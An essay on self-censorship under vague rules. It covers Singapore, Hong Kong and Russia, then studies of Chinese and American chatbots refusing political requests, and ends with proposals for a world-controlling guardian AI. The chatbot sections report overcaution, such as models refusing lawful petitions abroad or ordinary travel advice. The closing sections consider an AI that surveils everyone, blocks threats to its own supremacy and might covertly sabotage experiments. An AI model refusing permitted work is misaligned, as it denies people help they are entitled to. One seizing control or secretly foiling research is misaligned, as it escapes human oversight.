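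One of the three, Cherian George, was himself refused tenure. In 2009 the heads of Nanyang Technological University told him that he had met all the academic criteria but that the government objected. The only explanation they gave for the objection was a "perception" that he posed a "reputational risk". George therefore has a personal stake in the question, but he is also one of the few people who know what a university says in private. In *Censorship amid academic excellence* he reports that managers at the National University of Singapore shelved or cancelled events because of his reputation as a critic. By 2017 the researcher Tan Tarn How had documented 15 artists and activists who said that universities, polytechnics or schools had turned them down or let them go in doubtful circumstances.

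A refused job is mild compared with a Chinese prison, but it can be a severe penalty in a small country. Tan reports that once word gets round, every academic institution in Singapore rejects a blacklisted person. An American scholar who loses one post can apply to hundreds of other universities. If a Singaporean values her academic career at 50 and an opinion column at 1, a 1 in 40 chance of being blacklisted is enough to stop her from writing the column. The risk outweighs the column mostly because she depends on a single set of employers.

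The collective AcademiaSG (2021) surveyed academics in the social sciences, humanities, business and law at five Singapore universities. George and colleagues report the results:

| Question | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Felt free to pursue their broad research agenda | 84.3% |
| The same, among those who considered their research politically sensitive | 76% |
| Felt free to discuss controversial issues in class | 65.6% |
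| Did not feel free to engage the wider public outside academic venues | 37.8% |
| Did not feel free to invite guest speakers as they wished | 39% |
| Had been told to change or withdraw findings for administrative reasons, or knew someone who had | 33.7% |

Most academics therefore felt free to do research, but many were wary of addressing a wider audience. George and colleagues explain that critical work in scholarly journals seldom annoys the government, whereas newspaper commentary and prominent roles in advocacy groups do. This may be why Singapore's universities are so productive under a vague rule, since an economist who never writes for newspapers can ignore the markers. But the figures on research may overstate this freedom, because a scholar who gave up a sensitive subject years ago can truthfully say that nobody interferes with her work now. At the National University of Singapore,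 fewer than a third of the political scientists on the tenure track write about Singapore.

The survey also allows a rough comparison between written limits and guessed ones. Among academics who felt unable to invite the speakers they wanted, 55.4 per cent cited their institution's rules. Among those who felt unable to speak to the public, only 23.2 per cent said they needed permission, while 75.4 per cent said they held back because they believed the political system would be sensitive about it. Nearly the same share of academics felt constrained in each case, so the survey gives no sign that guesswork restrains more people than written rules do. Inviting a speaker and speaking to the public are different activities, though, and academics who need permission may still have to guess when the university will grant it.

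Only 198 of the 2,061 academics whom AcademiaSG contacted replied, just under 10 per cent. The 37.8 per cent comes to roughly 70 people. If nobody who ignored the survey felt the same way, the true share would be a little over 3 per cent. Singapore's Ministry of Education (2022) advised caution in generalising from the survey and called it unfair to assume that academics censor themselves. AcademiaSG's *Keeping academic freedom on the agenda* (2022) accepts that dissatisfied academics may have been more likely to answer. It adds that the survey may also understate the problem, because it left out people who had already quit, and some academics asked whether it was "safe" to take part or said that their colleagues had declined for fear of surveillance.

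Rice Media's *The Survey On Academic Freedom Raises As Many Questions As It Answers* also objects that the survey did not record respondents' fields of study, so it cannot be used to locate the markers. George and colleagues adjust for disciplinary background in their later analysis, so they evidently had some information about field, but they do not identify the riskiest subjects either.

### Hong Kong after 30 June 2020

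The rules in Hong Kong changed on 30 June 2020, when China's legislature imposed a national security law that took effect the same day. The law defines secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces broadly and punishes them with up to life in prison. Police made at least 100 arrests under it in the first six months, at least 24 of them involving charges over speech.

In *Self-Censorship Under Law*, Wang and Mayer (2022) took archived tweets that Twitter (now X) users had posted in 2019, before the law, and checked in 2022 whether each was still online. For comparison, they did the same for users in three other cities and for a random sample of users who had listed a location.

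| Users | 2019 tweets deleted from public accounts | Accounts made private |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 34.1% | 8.9% |
| Taipei | 33.9% | 11.1% |
| New York | 28.6% | 5.5% |
| Tokyo | 27.9% | 7.3% |
| Random sample | 15.0% | 6.6% |

Hong Kong users had deleted more than twice as many tweets as the random sample, which Wang and Mayer treat as a sign of self-censorship. But New Yorkers, who had little to fear from the law, had deleted nearly twice as many as the random sample too, so most of the gap between Hong Kong and the random sample probably has another cause. Wang and Mayer suggest that people in Taipei may also have feared the law, since it covers offences committed outside Hong Kong and many people in Taipei may need to travel to China. That is possible, but it does not explain the deletions in New York or Tokyo. The comparison also doesn't show when the tweets were deleted, so some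 may have been deleted before the law existed.

Their other evidence is stronger. They collected about 7 million tweets that 1,500 Hong Kong users had posted between January 2019 and mid-2022, and counted how many contained politically sensitive words, using a list based on terms that Chinese chat apps censor. The share of sensitive tweets peaked with the protests of August 2019, fell as the protests subsided and rose again in the summer of 2020. It dropped quickly after July and never recovered, while tweets about games, music, food and travel stayed steady throughout, as we would expect if users were censoring themselves.

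But the protests had also ended, and Wang and Mayer acknowledge that they did not separate the law's effect from other causes. Deleted tweets bias the estimate the other way. The researchers collected this set of tweets in August 2022, so it lacks any sensitive posts that users had deleted by then. If people mostly deleted old posts, the level before the law was higher than it appears in the data, and the real fall was steeper.

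Hong Kong users also wrote less and less about COVID-19, even during the city's huge wave of infections in March 2022, whereas talk of the virus in the random sample generally rose and fell with infections. Wang and Mayer were unsure whether the authorities would consider the virus sensitive. If users stopped discussing it out of fear, they censored themselves more than any obvious reading of the law required, but they may also have been tired of the subject.

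In early July 2020, days after Hong Kong's national security law took effect, the government-run public libraries took books by the activist Joshua Wong and the politician Tanya Chan off the shelves for review. The books were published before the law. The librarians worked for the government, so they had more reason than a private bookseller to guess what it wanted.

Newspapers had a harder time telling what was safe. *Apple Daily* closed in June 2021 after police arrested its executives and the authorities froze its assets. In December 2021 police raided the website Stand News, which closed the same day. A few days later another site, Citizen News, announced that it would close. Its founders said they were prompted by what happened to Stand News and could no longer see where the legal limits lay. Vagueness was part of their explanation, but they had also just watched police arrest colleagues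 at other outlets, and uncertainty about a small fine would probably not have led them to close.

Some people used the vagueness against the authorities. In *Unleashing the Sounds of Silence*, Riemenschnitter describes protesters who held up blank sheets of paper in a shopping mall on 6 July 2020, and walls of empty sticky notes where slogans had hung. A blank sheet contains no seditious words, so a police officer who wants to arrest someone for holding one has to explain what that person meant by it.

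The second security law, which Hong Kong's own legislature passed in March 2024, comes closer to a change in severity alone. It raised the maximum sentence for a first offence of sedition from two years to seven and kept the offence broad. In September 2024 a court sentenced a man to 14 months for wearing a T-shirt with a protest slogan. Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the American government, closed its Hong Kong office within days of the law taking effect, citing the safety of its staff. If residents now speak less than in 2023, the heavier sentence is more likely to be the cause than a change in wording. If they do not, the 2020 law may already have silenced most of the people a heavier sentence would deter.

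Turkey offers some evidence that arrests can silence people without a new speech law. Wang and Mayer cite a study of Turkish Twitter users after the failed coup of 2016, when the government arrested thousands of people with little due process, many because of what they had posted. Users deleted old tweets in large numbers and posted significantly less about some sensitive subjects. The government was also ruling by emergency decree, which made the law less certain.

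### Russia's wartime laws

In March 2022, days after invading Ukraine, Russia made it a crime to spread "knowingly false information" about its armed forces, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. The same day, the newspaper *Novaya Gazeta* announced that it would remove its reporting on the war, and the BBC suspended the work of its journalists in Russia. Four days later, the BBC resumed its English-language reporting from the country. *Novaya Gazeta*, which could not leave, stopped publishing at the end of the month after a second official warning. The warning was formally for failing to label an organisation as a "foreign agent", so other editors could not learn from it what they were allowed to write about the war.

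In July 2022 a Moscow court sentenced Alexei Gorinov, a district councillor, to seven years in prison under the new law for remarks at a council meeting. He had called the invasion a war and objected to holding a children's drawing competition while children were dying in Ukraine. After that, keeping quiet about the war at a small public meeting could hardly be called over-compliance with the law as enforced.

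Publishers faced different rules, with penalties that rose in stages. In December 2022 Russia extended its ban on "propaganda" for gay relationships from material for children to all material, with fines of up to 5 million roubles for companies. In November 2023 the Supreme Court declared an "international LGBT movement" extremist. No organisation of that name exists, so nobody can check whether they belong to it, yet taking part in an extremist organisation can lead to years in prison. In January 2024 a court in Nizhny Novgorod jailed a woman for five days over rainbow-coloured earrings.

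That April one of Russia's largest publishers, AST, withdrew James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room* and novels by Michael Cunningham and Vladimir Sorokin after an expert panel at the Russian Book Union, an industry body, judged that they broke the law. Such a panel gives publishers a clearer answer than the law does, but it also makes them give up whatever its members dislike. In a biography of the film director Pier Paolo Pasolini, AST blacked out the passages about his homosexuality, so it could still sell the book and readers could see how much was missing.

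In May 2025 police detained staff of two imprints belonging to Eksmo, another of the largest publishers, and investigators treated their books with gay themes as a matter of extremism. This makes AST's caution the year before look less excessive. Counting the titles that publishers withdrew before and after November 2023 would not separate the effect of harsher punishment from that of greater vagueness, because the court's ruling raised the penalty and made the ban vaguer on the same day.

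### Changing one thing at a time

The same difficulty affects comparisons between countries:

| Who | How clear the limits were | Usual or possible punishment | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet editors, 1950s to 1970s | Detailed on facts, unwritten on politics | Reprimand or loss of post | The state owned every publisher |
| Singapore's academics | Unwritten for public comment, clearer for campus events | Warning, refused job or tenure | A few universities, all subject to official clearance |
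| Hong Kong's Twitter users since 2020 | Broad offences | Up to life in prison | Most do not work for the state |
| Russian publishers since 2022 | Broad offences | Fines, then possible prison | Private firms that need the Russian market |

No two rows of the table differ in only one column. Soviet editors had a more detailed list than Singapore's academics, but they also had nowhere else to work. Hong Kong's Twitter users were the least dependent on the state and faced the heaviest sentences. Governments that want to frighten people tend to write broad laws that carry long prison sentences, so adding more countries to the table would not necessarily help separate the effect of vagueness from that of severity.

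To separate the effects of clarity and severity, a researcher could turn the example of the 100 topics into a game with real payments and fines and randomly assign participants to four groups. Two groups would know exactly which 5 topics were forbidden, and two would know only that the 5 were among a particular 40. Within each pair, one group would face a fine of 5 and the other a fine of 50. Participants who cared only about their expected earnings would behave like the writer in that example. Under the clear rule, they would drop the 5 forbidden topics at either fine. Under the vague rule, they would drop none at the lower fine and all 40 at the higher one.

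The effect of vagueness would thus depend on the size of the fine. Comparing China with a country that has clear rules and light punishments would not show how much of the difference in self-censorship came from vagueness and how much from severity.

The interesting result would be a departure from these predictions. If participants under the vague rule dropped all 40 subjects even when the fine was only 5, they would be avoiding uncertainty for its own sake. Mild but vague rules would then be more dangerous to open debate than the arithmetic implies, and Singapore's academics would look less unusual. If participants dropped none, the academics' caution would have to come from how much they stand to lose, such as a whole career, or from the explicit warnings many had received from their superiors.

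Such an experiment would still leave out dependence, since its outcome doesn't affect participants' lives outside the laboratory and no researcher can threaten them with prison. A survey experiment with working editors would be more realistic. The researcher could show every editor the same article and the same stated penalty, and vary only whether the rule names the forbidden subject or bans "harmful" content in general. Editors' real fears would influence their answers, so those who had seen a colleague lose a job might reject the article under either wording.

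## Chatbots built under Chinese content rules

A Chinese platform decides which of its users' posts to delete, but a company that builds a chatbot must decide what its own product will write before anyone asks it a question. Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. Researchers can repeat a request to a model many times, changing one detail at a time, which allows cleaner experiments than they could run on frightened editors. They usually measure the refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines.

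### How political duties reach a model

In the summer of 2023 the Chinese government issued its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. As Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Article 4 requires AI output to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. These phrases are as broad as those in the rules that already applied to platforms.

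Chatbots face a check before release that blog posts do not. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a safety assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. In 2024, 238 generative AI services completed this filing. Regulators also examine models after release. Pan and Xu quote the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, as saying that specialised teams audited how Chinese models answered politically sensitive questions. During a 2025 campaign, officials reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the software company 360 had improved its filter for political content.

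Technical documents turn these duties into procedures. In February 2024 TC260, a committee of China's standards body, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Its successor, the Standardization Administration of China's national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu and Alibaba's cloud company helped draft both documents, while BaiChuan worked only on the first and DeepSeek only on the second.

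The controls start with training text. Before a company collects text from a source such as a website, it must check a random sample, and it may not use any of the source if more than 5 per cent of it is "illegal and unhealthy". In the 2024 document this phrase refers to the Cyberspace Administration's existing lists, so the old ban on rumours applies to training text too. The company samples again after collecting the text, then filters all of it with keywords, software classifiers and human spot checks. TC260 also forbade training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. The 2025 standard does not repeat this ban in its section on training data, though companies must still combine foreign sources "reasonably" with domestic ones.

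After the main training run, companies train the model further on examples that people have labelled or written. Under the 2025 standard, the people who do this work need training in the relevant laws, and a reviewer must approve every example meant to make answers safer. These examples should cover all 31 risks in the standard's appendix, which include concerns shared by regulators everywhere, such as discrimination and copyright infringement, and others particular to Chinese censorship. A company can meet the standard by keeping a bank of questions likely to produce forbidden answers, adjusting the model and testing it again. At least 90 per cent of a sample of its answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

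Companies also filter live conversations. The 2024 document requires them to check what users type in every conversation, so as to steer the model towards "positive" content. Pan and Xu saw such filters in Baidu's Ernie Bot, where some questions prompted a suggestion to change the topic, and the earlier conversation then disappeared from the user's history. Because these filters are separate from the model, a company can add the name of a new scandal without retraining the model.

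### A limit on refusing too much

The 2025 standard does not allow companies to avoid most of these risks by making their chatbots refuse all political questions. A chatbot must refuse questions that are obviously extreme, or that obviously try to draw out illegal or unhealthy content, but "all other questions shall be answered".

According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that summarises AI rules, the standard requires a company to have one bank of at least 500 questions that its chatbot should refuse and another of at least 500 legitimate questions. Testers draw 300 questions from each bank. The chatbot must refuse at least 285 (95 per cent) of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 (5 per cent) of the legitimate ones. The duty to answer is in the standard's own text, but the percentages come from this secondary account.

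If this is right, the regulator has set a limit on over-compliance. A chatbot that refused everything would pass the test on forbidden questions but fail the one on legitimate questions, refusing 300 when the standard allows 15 refusals. Platforms that delete users' posts face no known equivalent limit.

The authorities have their own reasons to want chatbots to answer political questions, since a chatbot that refuses to discuss the Party's history cannot give users the Party's version of it. CSET, which translated both documents, notes that the 2024 one includes guidelines on how to answer questions about China's political system and history.

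How strict the limit on refusals is depends on which questions are listed as legitimate. A company could fill that list with questions about rivers and emperors, pass the test, and still refuse every question about a local protest, because doubtful questions would be on neither the list to answer nor the list to refuse. Because the test counts refusals, companies also have a reason to give evasive answers instead. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, since Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

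### Pan and Xu's 145 questions

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally asking each model every question in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from events that censors had suppressed on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They counted an answer as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I am unable". This method agreed with human and AI judgements more than 90 per cent of the time.

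| Model | Refusal rate when asked in Chinese |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% |
| Five American models (2023 and 2025) | 0% to 2.8% |

The models differed in accuracy as well as in refusals. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Language models also generate false claims about subjects that appear rarely in their training text, which could explain an error like this.

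DeepSeek also refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. Pan and Xu suspect that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong were the cause. If so, the refusal went beyond any plausible reading of the rules, much as Weibo's filter did when it caught the name of the violinist Wieniawski.

Thirty of the 145 questions concerned less sensitive subjects, such as regulations and historical events that people in China can discuss openly. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions, which is good evidence that Chinese models are not simply weaker or more reluctant in general. It is less useful for deciding whether regulation or censored training text explains the larger gap on the other questions. Pan and Xu checked that information on the 30 subjects was available on Baidu, so a model trained only on what Chinese censors had left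 online would also have learned about them.

To look at training text separately, Pan and Xu put the same questions to the models in English and Chinese. All the models refused more often in Chinese, as one would expect if censored Chinese text played a part, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. They conclude that training text cannot account for the whole gap. The test is imperfect because each model learns from text in many languages, so what it absorbed from Chinese sources may also affect its English answers.

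ChatGLM refused least often of the Chinese models and was the only one whose version came out before the 2023 measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but ChatGLM is a single model, and its academic origins may explain its openness instead.

### One request, three places

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models with requests for help instead of questions of fact. They compared four American models, four Chinese ones (ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6) and two smaller models that anyone can download.

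Their broadest comparison gave a weak result. They matched 58 requests for help with political abuses, such as rigging an election, with 58 equally harmful nonpolitical requests. The American models refused 64.7 per cent of the political requests and 94.3 per cent of the others, while the Chinese models refused 88.8 and 100 per cent. The gap was 29.6 percentage points for the American models and 11.2 for the Chinese ones, a difference of 18.4 points.

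To test whether the difference could be due to chance, Liu and colleagues went through all 70 ways of labelling four of the eight models "Chinese". About 17 of them produced a difference at least as large as the real one (p = 0.243), so the result is not good evidence that Chinese models focus on politics. The difference also disappeared when the researchers left out two lenient American models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Refusing a political request such as help with rigging an election is also hardly censorship.

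Their main experiment was better designed. They wrote 216 requests from an imaginary ordinary citizen about 18 policies, such as pension reform or protest zones. Half asked for help organising a lawful, peaceful event such as a petition drive or a strike, and the other half for help with something the citizen would do alone, such as writing an opinion article. Half of the requests supported the government's policy and half opposed it. Each request came in three versions, set in China, in a foreign democracy or in invented towns. Only the names of the places and the government changed, so a protest in Zhengzhou and Qingdao became one in Lisbon and Porto.

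| English-language requests | Refused when set in China | Refused when set abroad | Extra refusals when the request involved organising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | 49 points |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | 42 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | 19 points |
| All four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 27 points |
| All four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 14.5 points |

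The Chinese models refused 28.5 per cent of the requests set in invented towns, close to the rate for foreign countries, so their refusals were a response to China, not to place names as such. A general reluctance to answer can't explain the 62-point gap, because the same models received requests that differed only in their setting.

The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organising people, even in support of the government. On average, they refused 53.7 per cent of supportive requests that involved organising and 23.6 per cent of those that involved nobody else. This resembles King and colleagues' finding that Chinese censors deleted posts about protests whichever side they took. But companies differed widely, and DeepSeek refused about as often whether or not a request involved organising.

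A further check weakens the result about organising. Liu and colleagues included harmless requests about community events, such as a book drive for a library, and the Chinese models refused these 8 points more often when they involved organising people. The other 19 points would then be specific to politics, but the evidence for this extra effect was weak when the researchers allowed for having only four Chinese models (p = 0.26).

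Under the 2025 standard, a chatbot may refuse only requests that are obviously extreme or obviously seek forbidden content. A peaceful petition about pension reform meets neither condition, so refusing to help with one goes beyond the text. If the petition is in Chengdu, the refusal may still be what the authorities want, given how their censors treat collective action. But Doubao refused 61 per cent of the requests set abroad. These refusals are the clearest cases of over-compliance in the experiment, since it is hard to see what Beijing would gain from refusing to help with a petition in Paris, for example.

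When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, organising still raised refusals by almost the same amount, but the gap between requests set in China and abroad shrank from 62 points to about 18. In Chinese, the models gave only part of the requested help in about 23 per cent of their answers to political requests, compared with 2 per cent in English. Counting these partial answers as refusals widens the gap in Chinese to 32 points, still only half the gap in English.

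A cap on refusals could produce such hedging if regulators test chatbots in Chinese and count only outright refusals. Nobody has tested this explanation. Alternatively, companies may have spent more effort on the Chinese answers, which most of their customers read.

### Criticism that organises nobody

Chinese chatbots seem to allow less criticism than the platforms that King and colleagues studied, which left most of it online. The Chinese models refused 41.7 per cent of requests for help in opposing a policy without involving anyone else. That figure averages all three settings, and the share for criticism of China's government is presumably higher, because the Chinese setting raised refusals so much overall. The American models refused only 0.5 per cent of all requests that involved nobody else.

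An inability to tell criticism from organising doesn't explain the refusals by DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. Liu and colleagues gave the four models the same requests in Chinese and asked them only to label each one. These three correctly labelled 95.2 per cent of the political requests that organised nobody, which included support for the government as well as criticism, and 99.8 per cent of those that did involve organising.

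Doubao, by contrast, refused even to label the political requests about organising in China in 61 of 72 attempts, though it labelled the harmless community events without difficulty. The test therefore cannot show whether Doubao would have recognised the difference.

Liu and colleagues then checked how often each model had refused requests that it had itself labelled as not organising anyone. DeepSeek had refused 35 per cent of such requests, Qwen 18 per cent and Kimi 8 per cent. These figures are provisional because the labels come from the Chinese test and the refusals from the English one.

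Some of the refusals may come from a filter rather than the model. The researchers counted a request to Qwen as refused when Alibaba's platform blocked it. A filter could block a request for containing "opposition" and "Chinese government" before the model processes it. In that case, the filter misses a distinction that the model can make. The 2014 experiment by King and colleagues similarly found that keyword filters on Chinese websites also caught praise of the government.

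A company that runs a chatbot, like one that runs a platform, risks more by allowing too much than by blocking too much. The standard's limit on refusals is supposed to change that balance, but it does so only for questions similar to those in the bank of legitimate questions.

### Regulation, censored text or caution

In the same experiment, some refusals appear to have little to do with Chinese regulation. The American models refused almost nothing set abroad or in invented towns. But the published figures imply that they refused about 45 per cent of requests to organise something in China, and almost none of the requests only to write about China. Concern for the user's safety could explain this, because organising a protest in China is dangerous. It explains less of the Chinese models' behaviour, since they also refused many requests that involved only writing.

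The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found similar caution about other countries. The Board independently reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded by Meta through a trust. In March 2026 it tested ten models: two from DeepSeek, one from Meta and seven from other American companies. It sent requests from Australia for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Only five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities.

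On average, the models refused 34 per cent of the requests about the restrictive places and 14 per cent of those about the others. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59 and 16 per cent respectively, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30 and 0 per cent, and Grok 4 Fast refused none. The report contains conflicting figures for several other models, so the averages are safer to rely on than the ranking.

American law does not forbid a limerick about the king of Thailand, so regulation in the developer's own country cannot explain these refusals. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused to write a flyer, but the Oversight Board warns that models' stated reasons are not reliable explanations. When the models answered that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 57 per cent of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12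 per cent for the other governments.

Local law does not explain the result for Taiwan. Taiwan protects free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 per cent of requests for critical material about it, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other four permissive places. The model may have learned to treat anything to do with Taiwan as contentious, whichever government a user wants to criticise.

If a chatbot refuses to help someone in Brisbane who wants a flyer for a lawful protest against the Chinese government, that person loses help with speech that nobody in Australia has restricted. The reason for the refusal matters little to them. They were willing to speak, so they did not censor themselves, and Anthropic or Google may not have intended the loss either.

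The Oversight Board also asked the models whether users should support particular leaders and institutions, whether there were good reasons to protest against them, and whether they had done a good job. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's answers about China sided with the authorities, as did 84 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's. But only 2 per cent of R1's answers about Turkey sided with the authorities there, although Turkey also punishes critics. General caution does not explain this difference, because a model designed only to keep users out of trouble would have treated the two countries more alike.

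The Board used DeepSeek's models on Google's servers and switched off the additional safety filters there. The favourable answers therefore probably came from the training text or the later training, rather than from DeepSeek's own live filters.

Censored and official text influences models. Liu and colleagues cite *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), which found state-controlled media in the text used for training. Exposure to this material could make a model's answers more favourable to the leaders and institutions the material promotes. The effect requires no instruction to the developer, and it could reach American companies that collect Chinese text from the internet.

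State media explain praise better than refusals, though. A model may learn to praise the Party from newspaper articles that do so, but it does not learn from them to apologise and decline. Developers usually produce that behaviour through later training or a filter. Regulation is therefore the most plausible main reason why Chinese models refuse so many requests about China, with censored text adding to the favourable tone and the gaps in knowledge. Pan and Xu, as well as Liu and colleagues, stress that their comparisons do not prove that regulation caused the differences, because Chinese and American models differ in many other ways.

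Some Chinese companies publish versions of the same model from before and after its later training, which would allow a more direct test. If the early version described the Tiananmen massacre and the finished one refused, the later training would be responsible. If neither version could provide any information about it, the training text would be the more likely cause. Even a clear result would not show whether a regulator had asked for the refusal or the company had guessed that one would. Researchers would need the company's test questions and its correspondence with the Cyberspace Administration to determine that.

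## Would people hold back in the same way under a guardian AI?

Chinese chatbots refuse some requests because the state has told their makers what to forbid. Some writers on AI have imagined the reverse, in which an AI holds the power and people have to work out what it forbids. They describe a guardian AI, a hypothetical system that could stop certain dangerous acts anywhere while leaving other matters to people. The proposals are detailed enough to ask whether scientists and companies would stay well short of its limits, as Chinese editors do with the censors' limits.

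### What the proposals would forbid

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, thought that a benevolent AI much more intelligent than people would probably become a "Sysop", a single operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. If many powerful AIs each ran their own territory instead, he argued, one would sooner or later turn out to be an aggressor. And if every territory had perfect defences, nobody could stop a ruling class from creating and torturing trillions of minds inside one. The Sysop would intervene against anyone who tried to create and abuse another mind, even on a home computer, but Yudkowsky hoped that people would otherwise hardly notice it.

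The ban plainly covers the torture of a trillion minds. A researcher who trains a program by penalising its mistakes can't be as sure whether the ban covers her work, because nobody knows which programs can suffer. Yudkowsky's glossary leaves open whether a program that reproduced the processing in human vision would actually see red.

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a more limited system that would hold power for at most 200 years while people worked out how to create much more powerful AI safely. This "AI Nanny" would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that would permanently prevent the creation of much more powerful AI.

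The Nanny would have to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals, which include abolishing disease, involuntary death and scarcity. This prohibition is about as open-ended as the last item on the Chinese internet regulator's list of illegal information. A rival AI would certainly count, and an encryption method that hid people from the Nanny's surveillance might. Goertzel concedes that nobody could specify the goals precisely and calls this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution".

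The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a more general concept, the singleton, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton that people almost never noticed, because it might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security. Bostrom was defining a category, so he doesn't list what such a machine would forbid.

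*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), shows how a ban might be worded. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published Yudkowsky's text when the institute had a different name. Governments and inspectors would enforce the treaty, rather than a guardian AI, but a guardian might well have to enforce a similar rule.

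Part of the draft is very clear. It prohibits training an AI with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 model is estimated to have needed. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations requires approval and monitoring, and anything smaller requires neither. Over-compliance would be easy to measure, since a company that stopped at 8 × 10^23 operations would be 20 per cent below the limit.

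The research ban is much less clear. Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the treaty harder to verify. The restriction includes training methods that would "significantly" increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or "dramatically" reduce the computing power it needs, but the article doesn't define either adverb. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. A method that saved 30 per cent would equal about four months of ordinary progress, and the researcher who found it could reasonably think it wasn't dramatic. But according to the commentary on the article, the ban must cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", which would include hers.

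The drafters used broad wording because they worry that banning only today's methods would encourage researchers to develop others that fell outside the definition. This concern has nothing to do with intimidation. Chinese censors would have the same problem with a fixed list of forbidden words.

### The argument in steps

No published study appears to have compared self-censorship in China with how people might behave under a guardian AI, so the comparison here is an inference. Scher and colleagues touch on the subject when they hope that their research ban will do "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", but they are discussing how much the ban would cover. They leave open how much more people would give up out of caution.

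The argument that people would hold back runs as follows:

1. The guardian's power is overwhelming, so nobody can defy it or hide from it.
2. People cannot tell exactly where its limits lie.
3. Crossing a limit costs far more than stopping short of it.
4. People therefore abandon much that the guardian would have allowed.

### What overwhelming power changes

More complete enforcement would in one respect make people less uncertain about what is forbidden. In China, someone who posts a risky joke and hears nothing for a year has learned little, because the police may still investigate later. If a guardian AI stopped every forbidden act as it happened, people would know that anything that went ahead was allowed. Scientists could then learn the limits by watching one another's projects, much faster than Chinese journalists learn theirs from rumours about punished colleagues.

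A guardian AI with overwhelming power would also end the kind of disobedience that softens Chinese censorship, such as Weibo's failure to carry out some of the orders it receives. That loss would matter if the AI's limits were badly drawn, but it would come from enforcement, not from people holding back.

A guardian AI's visible power could still frighten people away from activities it would allow. In the survey experiment in Kazakhstan, perceived surveillance alone discouraged political expression. People who knew that Goertzel's AI Nanny was watching might likewise avoid subjects it would ignore.

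A guardian that stayed hidden, as Bostrom's machine might, would avoid this problem but create another. If it quietly made an experiment with a new training method fail repeatedly, the researchers would conclude that the method didn't work and publish that result, leading others to drop the whole approach. Some harmless work would probably be abandoned even though nobody had censored themselves.

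### Answers in advance

A guardian AI could answer researchers' questions, which Chinese censors generally avoid doing. The draft treaty sets up a division to tell researchers whether their work falls inside the ban, and requires each country's agency to explain the rules to people working in neighbouring areas. An AI could answer thousands of such questions at once. If it gave truthful answers about eight doubtful projects, one of which was forbidden, the other seven could go ahead and nobody would waste any money. The Chinese survey researchers whom Pierre Landry described could not get such answers.

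Answers would not remove all the uncertainty, though. A refusal can itself be informative. If a researcher asked about ten ways of building a more capable AI and the guardian objected to only one, she would have a good idea of which one worked. The guardian might therefore have to give vague answers where the danger was greatest. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. Since 1946 it has treated information about making atomic weapons as restricted from the moment anyone produces it, unless officials release it, so a physicist can be barred from sharing her own findings.

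An answer may also become outdated, because the draft would let officials change the definition of restricted research "in response to changing conditions". They would need this power, since nobody can foresee which discoveries will become dangerous. But a company planning a ten-year project needs an answer that will stay valid for ten years.

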